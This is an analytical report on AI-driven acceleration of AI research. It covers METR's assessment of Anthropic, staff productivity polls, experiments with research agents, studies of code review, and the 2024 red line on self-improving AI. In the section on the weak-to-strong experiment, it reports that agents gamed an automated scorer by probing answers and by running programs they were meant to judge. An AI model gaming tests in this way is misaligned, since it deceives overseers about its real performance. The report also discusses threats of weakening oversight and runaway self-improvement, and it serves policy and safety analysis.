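METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

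The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

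The internal models also affect what kind of acceleration the data show. Progress might speed up once and then hold its new pace, or it might keep getting faster, and comparing two average rates can't distinguish these cases. Mowshowitz concedes that a sceptic who looked only at public models could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which is consistent with his view, but the argument is based on only three recent internal models.

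METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index figure because it allows for more than noise in the scores. METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's staff disagreed, but most of those on the project came to accept the doubling. They had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since discoveries get harder and progress depends on ever more computing power.

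### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Before METR's assessment, an online analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raised the possibility that the model's jump in ability came from an unusually large amount of training compute, the usual explanation when AI models improve quickly. Mythos appeared to belong to a new and larger tier of Anthropic's models. If compute was the cause, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. The analysis could not determine whether it was the cause without reliable estimates of Anthropic's compute.

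METR had Anthropic's own figures and is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since then.

The 80% is the weakest of METR's main figures. Even with training compute ruled out, better ideas, better data and more staff remain possible causes. METR acknowledges that it may have overstated the acceleration by giving such factors too little weight. The published evidence also has no comparison group, such as research teams that worked without AI. METR checked interviews, surveys and internal records and found them consistent with AI being the main cause.

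METR's figures imply that AI caused most, but not all, of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of research, though people often report the result as "AI has doubled the speed of research". If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. The table shows the same calculation for each end of METR's range, ignoring any help AI gave before October 2025.

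| Pace now (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

AI mainly assisted people. METR found that it could not yet make major contributions to the central stages of model training without human help. According to KSL, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

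METR also looked for bottlenecks, which are central to the sceptics' economic argument. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in this assessment. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public report. The finding is a reason to doubt that a shortage of compute is about to stop the acceleration, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after a year, or at ten times the present pace.

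### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that gain.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's opinions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined the company's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools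 around it.

The survey could not support a claim of very low risk because its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the people who had given reassuring answers. It reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

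The questionnaire's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees in the questionnaire that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level for AI research, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended that Anthropic track more objective evidence, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. The November assessment used data on both.

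The first survey's framing might have led staff to understate what the model could do, whereas the Slack polls might have led them to exaggerate. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

One problem is that people tend to report how fast they work, while a company benefits from the value of what they produce. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant said AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference comes from people using the time saved on work that was not worth doing before. For example, a commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) says their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

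Amdahl's law also applies to one person's job. If a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes her 12 times as fast at that half, she is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. She may still answer "12" when asked how much AI speeds her up, if she is thinking about the code.

Research also depends on computing power, which widens the gap between one employee's gain and the company's. If labour accounts for one-third of research effort and compute for two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, a twelvefold gain for every employee would multiply research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. That is consistent with METR's estimate that the whole company has doubled its pace, so the polls don't contradict the measurement, though they may be inaccurate.

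Independent researchers have tried to turn Anthropic's claims into more careful estimates. In a METR note, Kwa started from the company's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His assumption is doubtful, given Anthropic's caveat about the eightfold figure.

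Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. For that to be literally true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving every technical employee four working hours for each one they have now, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes this as very unlikely. Its LessWrong version gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. That guess was for models from the spring, so it could have been right at the time and too low by October.

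### Objections to METR's figure

The AECI mainly uses tasks whose answers a machine can check. A model may improve quickly on those tasks but more slowly at research judgement, and METR says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work. METR found a large gap of this kind in a study published in March 2026, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems.

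This shows that benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is, but it doesn't by itself show that METR overstated the acceleration. If half of all passing solutions were unusable both before and after October 2025, the scores would be too high in both periods and the ratio between them would barely change. The objection holds only if the gap between scores and usefulness has widened. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic has increasingly tuned its models to its internal tests, which could have widened the gap. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

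Revenue, a natural outside check, doesn't settle the question. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. He attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. On these figures, Anthropic's own growth had not clearly accelerated.

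The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. METR acknowledges that there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be driving the change. An analyst who compared only the years before and after a new training technique could therefore mistake its effect for that of AI research automation. This explanation is consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. It fits the acceleration of 2026 less well, because METR believes AI's contribution has grown over that period.

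Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, points to inference compute as another input. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses computing power to run models that write code, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results. Every frontier developer has increased this inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball also mentions sceptics such as David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. These critics complained that the public report lacked empirical rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed material, or argued that spending on compute was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

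Ball's point about inference compute is consistent with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, because running more copies of a model on research tasks is how AI speeds up research. But if each increase in pace requires a larger increase in spending, Anthropic's future progress would depend on how many chips it can afford, and would slow when investors or customers stopped paying for more.

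Ball also asks who specifies the well-specified tasks. He suspects that human researchers very often do, following goals that managers and executives set. If so, METR found good evidence of weak recursion but almost none of the strong, autonomous kind. METR's statement that AI mostly assists people supports his view.

However, METR had already explained in May why this distinction may not be reassuring. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate research. METR replied that even if people still chose the overall direction, AI could greatly increase the pace of progress by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results. Ball concedes much the same about weak recursion.

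### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who was not on the assessment team, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Days before METR's report, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might cross the threshold imminently.

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower throughout the summer. In its August risk report, it said that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best task-based tests no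 longer distinguished between strong models. When it released Opus 5.5 in late September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's research with its own past. By the calculation in the table, METR's central estimate implies that research is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, so the August statement could still be true in October. METR nevertheless judged that the August report misled readers about the pace. It reviewed both the public report and a private version, and KSL quotes its verdict that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Updates* page dates that review 5 November, the same day as the main assessment.

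Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well below it. METR's baseline was the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The policy uses a stricter one, the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered much, which may be higher. METR's findings clearly meet the much easier requirement that AI be a plausible cause.

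Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also infers from the missing evidence that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That inference is weak because METR described much of the hidden evidence as ambiguous. The extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising, which two average growth rates can't establish. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But those figures come from Claude models rating Claude's work, so they may not be a reliable basis for predicting such a large change.

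A better reason to take METR's result seriously is that it surprised people who knew the field. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had predicted the result and thinks others should have too. People who expected little and changed their minds after seeing internal data are more persuasive than people whose view the data confirmed.

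McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis could directly test Cotra's claim if it gives the fastest sustained rate the company uses as its baseline.

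### How much of the speculative objection survives

Sceptics can no longer plausibly say that AI has had little effect on the pace of AI development, at least at Anthropic. Even those who reject METR's 80% figure entirely have to explain why Anthropic's models began to improve at almost twice the old rate when the company's training compute was growing no faster than before. Reasoning models and a slow baseline could explain part of that increase, but they would have to explain nearly all of it for the sceptics to be right.

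The doubt about a runaway process still stands. METR measured one company over about a year, on tasks with checkable answers, while people still directed the research. A lasting doubling would be a large change, but it would not show that each improvement was producing a bigger one. Some commentators now predict full automation by the end of 2027 with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

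The doubling alone might give lawmakers reason to act. If a law takes two years to write and pass, models improving at twice the old rate will make as much progress in that time as they used to make in four years. There is also less time for safety testing and for building defences against cyberattacks, whether or not the pace rises again.

The episode also supports a case for disclosure that doesn't depend on any forecast. In August the public had only Anthropic's account of its pace, which METR later found to be too low. METR was able to correct it because Anthropic chose to give it access, and no other frontier developer has published a comparable outside measurement. As long as access is voluntary, sceptics and supporters of regulation will be able to see the pace of only one company.

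## Experiments that gave AI agents research and coding work

METR measured how fast one company was improving its models while people still directed the research. It did not measure how much of the research AI agents could do alone. Outside researchers, and Anthropic itself, have tested this by giving agents a research problem and judging the results. The agents did nearly all of the engineering and beat human researchers on problems that were scored automatically, but they did badly when they had to decide which ideas were worth pursuing.

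### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper was not yet public, so the agents could not find the answer online. Each agent wrote its own paper on the question, and the human researchers, who had already spent months on the problem, graded it as they would a conference submission.

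The team used two research questions. The first was whether developers can measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable styles of behaviour, by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, such as clinical or financial records, starts losing accuracy on new cases. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and open access to the web.

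The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete formatted papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, most of the twelve collaborators the team asked had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents solved every technical problem they met except the software bug.

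The research was poor. The persona paper received 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the tabular-data paper received 1, a strong rejection. Both reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began after the first tests gave disappointing results. The tabular-data agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small tests, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper concluding that no signal inside the model would work, an inference that the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

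The agents could send drafts to another AI system that acted as a conference referee. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents ran some extra experiments in response, but mostly they narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither started again from a different idea. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

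### How far two case studies reach

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper. If that forecast was right, two attempts would both fail about half the time.

The similarity of the failures is stronger evidence than their number. Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular-data question with a different model in different agent software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent avoided some earlier mistakes by finding better data and spending its whole budget, which took just over two days. But its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no new contribution.

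A bigger weakness is that no human researcher was given the same question and six days to work on it. The original authors had taken months, and a capable person might also have failed in six days. The team replies that extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to the number. That is convincing about these agents, but it does not show how a person would have scored.

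The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so that others can check its interpretation. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic deliberately limits its ability to do frontier AI research. The pilot runs, which used Opus 4.8 without its step-by-step reasoning, were clearly worse than the main runs, so a better model might improve the results further.

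The finding about engineering is the more reliable half of the result, because a success shows that agents can do a task, while a failure shows only that they did not do it under particular conditions. The engineering finding is also the half that supports the case for concern.

### A problem with a score

The best-known success is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Results are measured on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

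Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum, without being told what steps to follow.

Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, cite this result as a sign that models are gaining research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. They call the project open-ended, but that description fits poorly. Anthropic explains in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The agents could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they had less need to judge in advance whether an idea was good.

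The comparison with humans is also uneven. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked about 112.

Because agents could check their scores without limit, some also cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On a coding task where the models were supposed to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the program instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the tricks.

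The legitimate methods transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, which was twice the human baseline for coding, while the second-best made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea in a simple form, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale. But the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 does not show that a commercial model would improve by a similar amount.

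A later experiment came closer to that. Anthropic had Claude reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery, and again scored the results on public benchmarks. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, against 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic does not present the comparison as a direct contest.

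In a test on a much larger model in the same project, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker model had improved a stronger one at close to commercial scale, so the earlier null result seems less likely to reflect a general limit. But the improvement was in behaviour on safety tests, not in research ability, and Anthropic did not check whether it would survive extensive further training. In the tests on smaller models, Claude had mostly refined published methods. For flattery, 98% of its proposals used a single published technique.

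### More code and fewer finished products

Even when AI agents do a task well, the organisation using them may gain much less than their performance on the task suggests. Two field studies of ordinary software work measured this difference.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can check before it is merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 a month, 2.09 times as many as the 21 in early 2025. After removing company-wide trends that affected all developers in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI increased the number of pull requests 1.46 times. They are more confident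 of the direction than of the exact size, and they consider the company close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review grew to cover 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The researchers caution that this measure misses slower damage, and they had no measure of the added code's value.

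These review figures are relevant to the fear that people will lose their understanding of AI research. Human checking declined within months at a company where people still set the goals, and there was no obvious drop in quality to alert anyone. If the same happens at a frontier developer, oversight could weaken long before any system works autonomously.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether AI tools lead to more finished software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Adopting all the tools, including agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use did not.

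They attribute this to people still reviewing the code and deciding what to ship. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in the formula for compute bottlenecks. If both inputs had equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise output at the next stage by only about 26%. This limit would no longer apply if AI also took over the reviewing and the decisions about what to ship.

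AI companies differ in important ways from this sample, which excludes software that companies build only for internal use. The final product of AI research is also a better model, not an app that needs customers. Still, Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern, with its code output growing far more than the pace at which its models improve. A legal threshold based on the share of code that AI writes would therefore poorly measure how much faster a company is moving.

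### Whether checkable tasks are enough

The contrast between the two sets of agents supports an argument in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever patterns produced correct answers. This makes models better at checkable problems, but he argues that the improvement does not show they are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves, such as changing direction when an approach fails.

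He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which amplifies the same sound until it becomes noise. He also draws on a survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which argues that every such loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement and is limited by the quality of that signal.

Wen's experiment supports part of the comparison. When the nine agents all began with the same instructions, they converged on a few similar ideas and progressed much more slowly. Giving each agent a different, vague starting hint kept their ideas varied, and even the agents with identical instructions scored almost three times the human baseline. A little human direction may be enough to keep the loop from degrading into noise.

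The main reply to Salvaggio is that faster AI development may not require much judgement from the machines. Many of the jobs involved are well specified, such as cutting the cost of a training run, raising a test score or making a program faster. Agents have already exceeded a human baseline in one such contest, training a small language model as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be necessary for faster development, and say they do not know how much frontier work depends on it. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still chose the direction, also supports the reply. Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for a lack of taste by running many cheap experiments, since they can stumble on what a gifted researcher would have guessed.

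This reply works only where a higher score means a better model. The agents that extracted test answers raised their scores without learning anything useful, and the method that failed to help Sonnet 4 had scored well on small models. Somebody has to design scores that avoid both problems. Wen and colleagues expect this design work to become the main bottleneck, in which case human judgement would still be needed, but at a different stage of the work.

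AI systems might eventually take over that stage too. The AI referees in the shadow evaluations rejected the same two weak papers that the human experts rejected. If the referees can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents, and open-ended research would become a task with a score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether the referees can do this, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same referees a mixture of strong and weak papers written by humans would test this inexpensively.

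### What would change the verdict

On present evidence, the objection that the danger is speculative is sound when applied to the claim that AI agents can run a research programme themselves, but much weaker when applied to the claim that they can speed one up. There is therefore more support for a separate risk category based on lost time for safety work than for one based on autonomous self-improvement.

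The experiments also illustrate the objection that a rule could be too broad. Both of Anthropic's successes were safety research, but the agents repeatedly proposed a change, trained a model and tested it, just as agents that improve a model's abilities do. A rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would have prohibited the work on Opus 4.8's behaviour unless it exempted safety research, and a company could then try to describe other projects as safety research.

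The case for a separate category would be stronger if newer agents regularly satisfied the original authors in shadow evaluations across dozens of questions, and did at least as well as human researchers with the same time and budget. Those results would remove the best public evidence that people remain necessary. A more direct warning would be if agents found a training improvement on their own that worked at production scale and produced a model able to find the next improvement with less time and computing power.

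A controlled trial inside a frontier developer could produce the opposite result. Suppose the company gave AI agents to some teams but not others, with equal computing power for experiments. If the teams with agents wrote far more code but improved the models no faster, AI research would be following the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found in ordinary software, and the argument from acceleration would be much weaker.

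## The 2024 red line on self-improving AI and the problem of defining it

In March 2024, two years before Anthropic's agents ran their own experiments, a group of scientists proposed a rule against self-improving AI. They were in Beijing for the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together researchers from China and the West. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. The group agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. Four concern power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The other, on autonomous replication or improvement, is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ..." (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next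 day. The officials responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

The scientists added that the ban includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Later writers often change the wording. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases it more broadly, as a ban on an AI system improving "itself or other AI systems". The difference matters for cases such as Claude Sonnet 5 correcting the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8. The original wording might not cover that work, because it changed an existing model instead of creating a new one, but the paraphrase clearly would.

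The words "be able to" forbid an ability, so a company could cross the line by owning a system that could improve itself, even if the system never did. This makes sense as a precaution, because such a system might act before anyone noticed, but it is harder to prove that a system lacks an ability than to check whether it has done something. The scientists wanted developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the line. They also asked for methods of turning the red lines into workable tests before the danger became real, so they did not regard one sentence as a finished rule.

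### What counts as human approval

Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They complained that the red line's criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Suppose an AI system proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs the tests and produces a one-page summary. An engineer who reads the summary and clicks "approve" has given explicit approval, but she may not understand the change.

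Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would answer without AI help. Respondents would need to understand the design and code thoroughly, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can. This would make approval testable, although the auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough.

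Clymer and colleagues instead left "approval" undefined and described four safeguards that developers should have as AI agents take over more of the work. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research. They should also protect their software well enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing it.

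The paper sets two deadlines for these safeguards. The safeguards on understanding and misuse of computing power are due by the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues consider this point reached when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its researchers and engineers. Disclosure and strong security are due by the time AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and the help of at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities here mean the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach the second point.

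The layoff test is more precise than "approval", but it is still hard to apply. If research output is proportional to staff numbers, laying off half the staff would halve it, and a company would meet the test once AI agents had doubled its output. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, losing half the staff would cut output by only about a fifth, and a gain of about 26% from AI agents would be enough. METR's central estimate implies that AI makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as they otherwise would. If that is a fair measure of research output, Anthropic has passed the test only under the second assumption.

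Clymer and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they see their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They believe most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company should start preparing long before it reaches either threshold. A legislator who wants an enforceable duty would need to add a date or a trigger.

### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

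Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers whether such a line would work. They invited 182 and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The interviewer raised the Beijing wording where it was relevant.

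The participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. One frontier researcher said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what a crude rule requires.

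Almost all participants favoured more transparency, according to the abstract. Only five clearly said they preferred it to red lines, though often without being asked. A person can consistently want both, so the study is better evidence for reporting rules than against red lines.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement, whereas one doctoral student said people who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants thought company staff had learned from seeing earlier objections fail. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Both explanations are plausible, so the split does not show which group is right. The interviews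 took place before Anthropic's models began to improve faster, so the academics might answer differently now.

Accounts of the study differ on how many participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The paper's abstract gives 20 of 25, and its lead author, Field (2026), repeats the figure in his essay in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. Bodkin and colleagues, reading a chart in the same paper, count 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk. That category is broader, because a risk can be serious without being among the most severe and urgent, so it should have produced a higher count. The difference may come from the method, since the researchers had Claude classify each transcript for the charts and allowed it to answer "unsure", while Field identified the themes himself. The paper's text does not break down the figure of 20.

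It is safe to say that a majority of participants held this view. Neither number is good evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because 157 of the people invited did not take part and the team found many participants through their work on the subject or through other participants. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus in the field.

### Why a more concrete line can miss the danger

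A forecasting researcher in the study stated the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

A ban on "runaway self-improvement" would name the feared outcome, but an inspector could not tell on a given day whether a company had broken it. Drafters therefore look for something measurable. Several participants suggested METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system completes about half the time. One frontier researcher mentioned 40 hours as a milestone, perhaps five doublings away. He expected a doubling every four months, which would put it at about spring 2027.

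A law that restricted models with a 40-hour horizon would be far easier to enforce. But it would cover a model that could spend a week moving a hospital's records to a new database, even if that model was bad at choosing experiments. It would also miss a company that ran thousands of agents on two-hour experiments, although Anthropic's agents succeeded by running many cheap experiments. The drafters could limit the test to research tasks, but they would then have to decide which tasks count as research, and companies could divide a long project into short ones. The horizon would also be hard to measure reliably because, according to Field, it is difficult to assemble test tasks that take people several days.

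One participant said it would be a meaningful sign if an AI system could train a mid-sized model with very little human help, a milestone that has already been partly reached. Field reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, has since built a system in which an agent edits training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Another participant had predicted that researchers might reach some early threshold and find that "it's just like not that big of a deal". A threshold that is crossed without disaster can still be useful as a warning, but it is much harder to defend as a prohibition.

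### Eight practices and three definitions

The same difficulty affects three definitions that lawmakers might use. The first is the 2024 wording. The second is "strong recursion", Dean Ball's term in Hyperdimensional for AI that develops its successor autonomously. The third is a twofold acceleration caused by AI, roughly the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

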